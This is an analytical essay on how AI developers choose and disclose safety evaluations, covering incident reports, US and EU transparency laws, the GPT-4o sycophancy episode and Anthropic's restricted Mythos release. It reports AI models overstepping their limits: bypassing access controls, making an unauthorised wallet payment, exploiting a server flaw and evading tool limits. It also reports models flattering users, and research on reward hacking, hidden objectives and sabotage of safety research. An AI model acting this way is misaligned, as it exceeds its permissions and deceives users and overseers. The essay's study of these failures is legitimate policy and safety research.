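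By mid-October the total had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. On 26 June, another model found a cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it without permission. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, between nine and 14 weeks later, and disclosed it in October, roughly two to six weeks after discovering it.

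Most of the delay in the wallet case therefore came from poor monitoring, which a publication deadline would not have helped. But in the wiki case, employees say the company already knew. The newest of the 19 incidents happened on 6 October and was public within ten days, which suggests that OpenAI can act promptly once it notices a problem and decides to report it.

That decision remains voluntary, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that the list is complete. The list also covers only misalignment, so if the company found that one of its chatbots was making lonely users lonelier while behaving as designed, the finding might not be included.

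#### Anthropic's investigation

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

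Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations had asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without that information readers have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. The company presented the report as one of a series of more frequent accounts of model behaviour. In July and September, it had published two reports on more serious cybersecurity incidents.

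Companies that disclose more incidents can look worse than their rivals. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collected 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company chose to publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. Companies shared two further incidents only on condition of anonymity. The public descriptions were often so brief that the incidents were hard to grade, so outsiders can have little to analyse even when a company discloses many incidents.

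### What the law requires developers to publish

Three sets of rules now cover some of this information. The table describes their main requirements for the largest developers.

| Rules | What the public receives | What goes to the authorities | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and reports; serious incidents | Companies choose whether to sign; the Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
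| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and model reports similar to California's | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these developers release such a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.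 The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

For the models it covers, this law makes it harder to omit system cards, as happened in 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A system card will therefore probably mix legally required and voluntary material, and readers may find it hard to tell which is which.

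The rules on incidents give the public less information. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the report goes to a state office and is not public. The definition is also narrow, covering cases in which a loss of control causes death or injury, or a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover events like the one on the German wiki.

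European rules may have covered the wiki incident. Nolan reports that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. A regulator may therefore have known about the incident while the public did not. That is better than no one outside the company knowing, but it does not help researchers who want to study such failures.

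None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to publish a list of every test it planned or ran. In the illustrative example, a company could summarise only the lowest of its five estimates, and an outsider might never learn that the other four existed. A regulator that heard about them could perhaps call the summary misleading.

### What medicine learned from registering trials

Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared published papers with the records of the US drug regulator, which covered 74 trials, both published and unpublished. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Only three of these were published as negative or questionable, 11 were published in a way that made the drug appear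 to work, and 22 were not published.

Turner and colleagues could calculate these rates only because the regulator had a nearly complete list of trials. A public register gives everyone such a list. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients, and a US law of 2007 requires the organisers of many trials to report results within a year of completion. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* by Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of the trials due to report had done so on time. But with a register, anyone can see which results are missing and who failed to report them.

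A register for safety evaluations could record the model, question, method and threshold before the test, along with a deadline for the developer to report the result. It would be harder to run than a register of drug trials. A drug trial is difficult to hold in secret because it needs patients, doctors and months of work, but a developer can run an automated test in an afternoon and see the result before deciding whether to register it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* raises the same concern about registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before the results are known. A company that already holds the data could check the results before proposing the study.

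Preregistration also allows researchers to change their plans. One paper from the 2020 election study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, but not Meta's 63 temporary measures. A register works best if someone independent can compare it with what happened. For AI tests, an auditor could check the entries against the developer's logs.

Developers would have reasonable objections to registering every test. They run huge numbers of small tests during training, and an entry might reveal an unreleased model or a dangerous question. A practical register could cover only the tests that inform a release decision and keep sensitive entries confidential until after the launch. Outside evaluators would be a good place to start, because at least two organisations already know about each of their tests.

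### Do developers publish less of their bad news?

Prediction 4, that developers publish unfavourable results less often than favourable ones, remains unsettled because no AI developer has released the complete list of tests needed to check it. The 2026 disclosures are evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, that developers publish only favourable results. They are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because OpenAI announced its framework after journalists had exposed an incident the company had not disclosed. Many of the cases also involved models in training or testing, and these are probably less damaging to admit than evidence that a popular product harms its users.

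The prediction looks more plausible for those more damaging results. The leaks from Meta and the complaints from OpenAI's economists both concern the effects of a company's products on people, and developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined. But this evidence comes mainly from leakers, former staff and gaps in the record. In a fair test, researchers would collect every evaluation that informed a release over one year, ask independent experts to rate each result as good or bad news for the developer without telling them whether it was public, and compare the publication rates for good and bad news.

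## Which harms are left unmeasured

Nobody has studied some harms, so there are no findings about them to withhold, leak, delay or soften. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines undone science as research that is unfunded, unfinished or generally ignored by scientists, although social movements or other civil society groups think it could benefit the public broadly.

### How to recognise neglect

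One of their case studies concerns people who live beside refineries and chemical plants and suspect that the fumes make them ill. Regulators usually sampled the air for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. Residents used cheap devices called buckets to take samples over a few minutes, often when a plant was flaring gas or had just had an accident. Officials objected that these samples couldn't be compared with long-term averages. This was true, but it left open whether short peaks of pollution matter more for health than the average does. In the town of Norco, the residents' readings prompted Shell to start extensive monitoring in 2002, but Shell also concentrated on long-term averages, so the question about peaks remained unanswered.

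Frickel and colleagues argue that research tends to follow the interests of privileged groups, because those groups set the priorities of public and private funders. People outside industry also disagree about what scientists are neglecting. At a leading British breast cancer charity, very few of the women interviewed wanted to influence its research priorities, while campaigners elsewhere in the movement thought scientists were neglecting environmental causes. Activists can also prevent research. Some American addiction researchers avoided trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because supporters of abstinence would object.

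A missing study is weak evidence of commercial influence. Calling a harm neglected also requires some idea of how much research there should be. Nobody has calculated the right amount for AI, so researchers can only compare a company's effort with something else, such as what universities study, what outside evaluators report or what the same company did a few years earlier.

### Companies and universities leave similar gaps

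Strauss and colleagues used universities as their benchmark. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words connected with high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive".

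These high-risk topics made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Both figures are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not of the safety papers. The table converts the counts for each topic into rates. (A paper with half its authors at a company counts as half a company paper.)

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 16 | 8 |
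| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Behavioural effects | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The overall gap is small. The companies wrote the equivalent of 67 papers on these topics in just over five years and would have needed about 26 more to match the universities' rate. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers than universities did to safety and reliability in general (16% against 12%), although they concentrated on alignment and testing before release.

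The differences between topics are larger. Companies studied accuracy at twice the rate universities did, but medical settings and misinformation at less than half the universities' rate. This fits prediction 1, that effort follows business value, because customers notice when a model invents a fact, while many of the people harmed by misinformation are not customers. But both groups had about the same low rate of research on behavioural effects, which include persuasion, addictive design and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Only six company papers and 16 academic ones covered these effects, and none dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

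If profit were the main reason for that last gap, universities would probably have filled more of it. But they may have been unable to, because companies hold the records of how people use chatbots. In that case, university research is a poor benchmark, because companies limit it too.

The keyword method is also crude. A search for "addictive" can miss a paper on loneliness or emotional dependence. The behavioural keywords include "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well during training, and papers on it may have nothing to do with users. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, so their figures describe published research, not developers' pre-release tests. Their data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released an update with a behavioural fault that it had not tested for.

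### What developers report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares developers with outside evaluators. The research team read 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The team looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

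Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so an outsider who never studied bias, for example, is missing from the data, while a developer who never studied it scores 0. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation is.

Commercial motives do not explain the whole gap either, since organisations without a product to sell evidently leave these subjects out too. In the reports published at release, companies and non-profit developers both averaged 0.56. Universities that had built models did slightly better, at 0.77, and government developers did worse, at 0.36. The average for all developers is also 0.77, probably because it includes results they published after release. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less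 because they have fewer resources, so their score may have a different cause from the companies'.

#### Labour and the environment

Only 15 of the 186 release reports, or 8%, covered the labour of data workers and content moderators. Outsiders rarely covered it either, because they depend on developers for the facts. The paper attributes the gap in developers' reports to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is reasonable for the psychological effects of moderating violent content, which are hard to measure, but less convincing for basic facts. A developer or its contractor needs no new method to report how many people it hired, in which countries, and what it paid them.

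Environmental costs are a better test of the commercial explanation, because developers used to report them. The average score for reporting them was at least 2 in the second and third quarters of 2022, but below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. These averages can be distorted because different developers release models in different quarters, but the team also found declines within individual companies. The difficulty of measuring these costs cannot easily explain why a developer would stop reporting them after once doing so in detail.

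One interviewee from a company called the environment "a touchy subject" and thought that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Another pointed out that emissions can be hard to calculate because the emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on where the data centre is, which some computing providers will not reveal. A developer could still publish its electricity use, but it might hesitate because rivals could use the figure to estimate how much computing went into a model. That would also be a commercial reason, but a different one from hiding a harm.

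#### Bias and political pressure

Reporting on bias also fell, but less steadily. The average score dropped from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 two years later, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the recovery may not have lasted.

In September 2025, the team interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, who gave several reasons for neglecting bias. One said it was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another thought that no proper tests exist because bias depends so much on context. Sensitive content received more attention, partly because it is easier to define and partly because companies fear that an offensive answer will damage their reputation.

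An interviewee at a company gave the most direct support for prediction 1, saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is one anonymous person's account, and colleagues might describe their motives differently, but it is still useful evidence because few employees have an obvious reason to make their employer's motives sound worse than they are.

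The study did not count evaluations that developers ran with UK AISI, METR or Apollo Research, because those covered other subjects, such as biosecurity, so it cannot show whether developers moved their effort from bias to weapons or simply did less on bias. Anthropic, for example, averaged 0.51, but a company with that score could still be testing extensively for catastrophic risks.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

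On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

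OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It decided to trust the users' approval over the testers' doubts, which it later described as "the wrong call".

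Like Louisiana's pollution averages, the A/B test could hide serious harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a trial of 10,000 people, that would be about 15. Even if the update had seriously harmed all 15, their ratings would hardly have changed the average, and some of them might have given it a thumbs-up.

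Researchers already knew about the problem. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Strauss and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Anthropic, that found people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance on chatbots. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial of chatbots' psychological and social effects that the company had run with the MIT Media Lab. Much of the science existed, but OpenAI had not made it part of deciding whether to release a model.

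This fits the commercial explanation fairly well. OpenAI checked whether people liked the product but had no comparable check on whether it was good for them. However, the company says that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, and that such use had not been a primary focus. It withdrew the update within days even though the trial users had liked it, which a company interested only in engagement might not have done.

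### Lawsuits over users' mental health

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy. Raine's conversations with ChatGPT began in September 2024, so the case is mostly about how the product behaved before the withdrawn update.

Seven more lawsuits, filed in November, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). A suit filed in December alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch one day before Google (Fortune, 2025).

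Lawyers for another family had counted at least 18 related cases in California by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Florida's attorney general brought the first case by a state that month. Eight more states sued on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of these states' claims resemble claims that states had recently settled with Meta. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families taking their cases to a San Francisco courtroom in November. These are all allegations, and plaintiffs have an interest in making the testing look as bad as they can.

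The lawsuits have increased the share of this harm that OpenAI can expect to bear, whatever the courts decide. If prediction 1 is right, the company should test for this harm more.

### The tests that OpenAI added

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that every future model would undergo standard tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped, including by writing ideal answers and rating responses.

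OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. A language model graded answers to deliberately difficult conversations, and each score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. The new tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5, so the company ran them on it afterwards.

| Test | Available in August 2025? | August version | October version |
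|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mental health emergencies | No | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 51% | 98% |
| Self-harm (user's intent) | Yes | 87% | 93% |
| Self-harm (instructions) | Yes | 81% | 89% |

The model did much worse on the two subjects that OpenAI had not been testing, and improved quickly once OpenAI had a test. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores in August do not describe ordinary use. Still, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350,000 people out of 500 million. Many would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure measures how many people need a careful answer, not how many the product has harmed.

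The subject is hard to measure. Clinicians judging the same response agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI had a usable test six months after the sycophancy episode, so difficulty at best partly explains why it didn't have one earlier.

The timing also makes the role of the lawsuits less clear. Before the Raine family sued, OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests, and had written in the original GPT-5 system card that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The bad publicity in April may have been enough to prompt these steps, or staff may have been worried about users. Fear of being sued could also have contributed, because another chatbot company, Character.AI, already faced lawsuits over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

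Some of the later improvements seem to have required little sacrifice from OpenAI. OpenAI tested short summaries that give GPT-5.5 Instant safety-related context. Safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, and users showed no meaningful preference between the responses in everyday chats. Gilbert's theory predicts that companies will adopt such easy remedies. OpenAI's changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5 are better evidence of restraint, since some users complained that the changes went too far.

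### Persuasion and the risks that OpenAI tracks

In April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's most formal testing process. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. Shortly afterwards, it added sycophancy to its release tests.

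Persuasion was feasible to test. Strauss and colleagues cite an evaluation of frontier models in which Phuong and colleagues rated persuasion a higher risk than cybersecurity. Anthropic was still testing its models on a simulated influence campaign in 2026. Bengio and colleagues kept a chapter on influence and manipulation when they narrowed their report that year. They found that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

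The economics of externalities could explain why the two harms fared differently. A bereaved family can read the conversations, connect them with the death and sue, but a voter persuaded by a chatbot may never realise it.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI sincerely concluded that persuasion did not belong in a framework for severe harms. The company may also have kept studying persuasion after dropping it from the list. Two harms at one company are too few to choose between these explanations. The economic explanation would be much more convincing if other developers generally kept harms that produce lawsuits on their lists and tended to drop equally serious harms that have no plaintiffs.

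### Does testing follow business value?

Prediction 1 has reasonable support as an account of which harms developers choose to study. Companies study accuracy more than misinformation, and they report far more about sensitive content than about labour. The fall in environmental reporting is the best evidence, because neither difficulty nor a lack of data explains it well. Political pressure is a serious alternative explanation for bias, although the two explanations can overlap if a company plays down bias to keep government customers.

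The prediction does much less to explain why these subjects receive so little attention overall. Universities studied behavioural effects as rarely as companies did, and non-profit developers reported no more about social impact. Universities may have been held back by lack of access and non-profits by lack of staff, in which case business value is only one of several causes. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and concern about existential risk.

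### Do developers blame users more than design?

Prediction 3, that evaluations attribute harm to users or attackers more than to product design, fits OpenAI in early 2025 quite well. After the sycophancy episode, the company wrote that the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also had tests for behaviour such as hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Strauss and colleagues found a similar emphasis in AI companies' public disclosures about risk. Social media researchers have also studied what users share more than how platforms are designed.

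The prediction fits less well after that. OpenAI published a detailed account of how its training choices had made the model sycophantic, and promised to consider blocking launches over problems with personality or other behaviour. The new tests also measure the model's behaviour rather than the user's.

Safety evaluations of chatbots still leave out much of the product's design. A typical test begins with someone who is already distressed or attached to the chatbot, and scores the reply. A model could pass every time even if its warm personality and long memory had helped to create the attachment over several months. In August 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. It has since tested such conversations, but again by scoring the replies.

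OpenAI could measure more directly how design affects users, because it already runs A/B tests and has taken part in a randomised trial of how chatbots affect people. For example, it could turn off long-term memory for a random group of consenting users and, after three months, compare their loneliness with that of other users.

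## Testing the commercial explanation against other explanations

Commercial interests could explain why a developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, but so could other motives. The company's leaders may fear a catastrophe, a government may want the tests, lawyers may worry about lawsuits, or staff may test what they know how to measure. These motives often lead to the same tests, so the most useful evidence comes from predictions made in advance and from decisions that cost a company money.

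### A forecast based on incentives

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, predicted which kinds of safety research AI developers would neglect. They collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked whether research on each topic could improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful.

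| Topic | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Human feedback (training models on people's judgements) | 31 | 39% | Remains common |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% | Remains common |
| Robustness (behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile situations) | 10 | 13% | Remains common |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Remains common |
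| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design (inherently safer kinds of AI) | 2 | 3% | Little growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms (test models that researchers train to misbehave) | 1 | 1% | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Little growth |
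| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

The most common topic fits the commercial explanation well. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult people and also much more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the companies' values out of their forecast. All three companies began partly as attempts to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear how that aim would affect their choice of topics, and profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Leaving out values makes the forecast a fairly clean test of incentives, though a less clean test of the commercial explanation, because one of the three incentives is regulation.

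Interpretability research was already hard to explain commercially in 2024, since most customers would hardly notice progress in it. Anthropic had written 12 of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history might explain this better than general corporate incentives. They had set values aside in their analysis but had to consider them again for interpretability, the second most common topic.

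The count covers only published papers, so the figure of 11% for safety evaluations says little about how much testing the companies did.

### The forecast about model organisms

The forecast about model organisms is the easiest to check. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on humans would be too difficult or dangerous. In AI, researchers train a fairly simple model to have a fault, such as deceiving people, and then see whether safety techniques remove it. The method can also test evaluations, because researchers know what fault they planted and can check whether an evaluator detects it.

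Delaney and colleagues expected this work to remain unattractive to companies. News that a company had built a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. The research might also make a company look negligent in court, because it would have known about a danger before anyone was hurt. And a company learns little from simple test models about how to improve its products. They thought Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method, might be an exception.

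Anthropic continued to publish such research in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research.

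OpenAI took up the method too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on wrong answers in narrow subjects and found that the models began to misbehave much more broadly. The evidence for Google DeepMind is weaker. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) had two Google DeepMind researchers among its co-authors, but its lead authors worked elsewhere, and the 2024 study attributed papers to a company mainly by first author.

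The method has also become cheap enough for people outside the leading companies to use. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes training GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on insecure code to make it misaligned. The researchers then asked it eight questions 100 times each and used another model to score the answers. Delaney and colleagues had worried that the field might progress slowly without outside money, but work of this kind doesn't need a developer's budget or permission.

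Anthropic's papers fit the exception, but OpenAI's paper counts against the forecast, which was therefore wrong about at least one company. The commercial explanation could still be right if the research became more useful after 2024. Incentives may have changed once researchers found that ordinary training on bad code, or on tasks a model could cheat at, might cause wider misbehaviour. This made the subject relevant to products, because customers who pay for a coding assistant do not want one that cheats. A few papers are not enough to establish how much the companies' priorities changed, which would require repeating the 2024 count with the same rules.

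### What the rival explanations predict

Each rival explanation makes at least one prediction that the commercial explanation does not make by itself.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about catastrophe | Companies with similar customers but different leaders and staff test for different harms |
| Government security priorities | Testing follows what security officials fear, and changes when their priorities change |
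| Liability | Companies avoid looking for faults they could not repair, even if the research is cheap |
| Ease of measurement | Universities and non-profits neglect the same harms as companies, and all of them begin testing once a good test exists |

#### Beliefs about catastrophe

Anthropic's unusual interest in interpretability and its long chapter on model welfare both fit the first prediction. Beliefs may also explain why some harms are neglected. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may spend less time on ordinary errors and bias, even if they have no product to sell.

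In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots. She also describes the company's safety stance as a "veneer" that it used in marketing. Both criticisms could be true, but they suggest different causes. If the company's leaders sincerely worry about the wrong risks, removing the profit motive would not correct their priorities.

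#### Liability

The liability explanation overlaps with the commercial one because damages cost money, but liability can either encourage or discourage testing. Suppose an undetected fault would cost a company $10 million in damages, while a fault it had found and failed to repair would cost $30 million because a court would consider the company negligent. If a test is certain to find the fault and the company can repair it with probability *r*, its expected damages after testing are $30 million × (1 − *r*). Testing reduces expected damages only if *r* is more than two-thirds.

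This calculation ignores the cost of the test and assumes that the company would release the product anyway. But it shows why fear of lawsuits could encourage tests for faults that are easy to fix and discourage research on deception, which developers do not know how to remove reliably. The publication of model organisms in 2025 therefore suggests that liability was not the main influence on deception research. This evidence is modest because the main lawsuits against OpenAI concerned users' mental health.

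#### Ease of measurement

Difficulty probably explains part of the neglect that companies share with universities and non-profits, but it does not explain biological testing well. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, although passing them did not show that it was high.

Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial. The trial's results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that mainly wanted convenient numbers would have had good reason to switch subjects.

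### The US government's influence on testing

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

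Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes part of this from the customer's side. The company apologised that Mythos 5 was unavailable, then restored it for some US organisations after the government approved. A developer that has lost its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to run whatever tests officials want, even if no customer has asked for them.

The government's priorities would explain a focus on cyberattacks and weapons, and political pressure could explain some of the neglect of bias. But the 2026 arrangements cannot have created this agenda, because Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with its emphasis on catastrophic misuse, in September 2023, a month before President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety results. Companies may have expected regulation, but Anthropic was still running extensive biological tests in February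 2026, when it complained that safety had gained little traction with the federal government and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness.

Government influence should be easier to detect from now on. If the framework covers some dangers but not others, researchers can compare how testing changes for each group. But the government would first have to disclose the framework's contents, which it was refusing to do in early November, according to The Information (2026).

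### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Prediction 5 was that developers rarely choose tests that threaten revenue. Anthropic's decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available is one of the clearest apparent exceptions. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The main concern was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

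On 7 April 2026 Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

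The real cost to Anthropic is hard to calculate. Honouring a credit worth $100 at the listed price costs the company only the computing used, perhaps much less than $100. The larger cost was probably the sales it gave up, though some customers who wanted Mythos would have bought Anthropic's older models instead. Several partners were also large potential customers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the model to participants through their own cloud services.

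The Responsible Scaling Policy apparently did not require the restriction, according to a passage from the system card quoted in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Anthropic had therefore restricted a valuable product voluntarily, which is evidence that it would sometimes give up revenue. But this is weaker evidence against prediction 5, which concerns tests that could *force* a company to give up revenue.

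The restriction also lasted only nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

#### Caution as advertising

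Sceptics have a commercial explanation for the restriction. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely capable. Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warnings, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about system cards. GPT-4's card included a well-known story about the model deceiving a person during a test, but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it. The magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound frightening because such stories are superb advertising. It adds that companies publish these documents voluntarily, which was true of GPT-4's card in 2023 but is no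 longer always true under California's SB 53.

Whether the restriction was mainly advertising depends partly on whether the danger was real. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that much of what Mythos could do might already have been possible. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison pointed to the thousands of serious flaws the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

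If the danger is real, Anthropic has a good reason to wait, but it could still benefit commercially. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds the company's actions economically understandable and argues that the company is unusual in how it justifies them. Cynics use those justifications against the company, but much of its appeal also comes from them.

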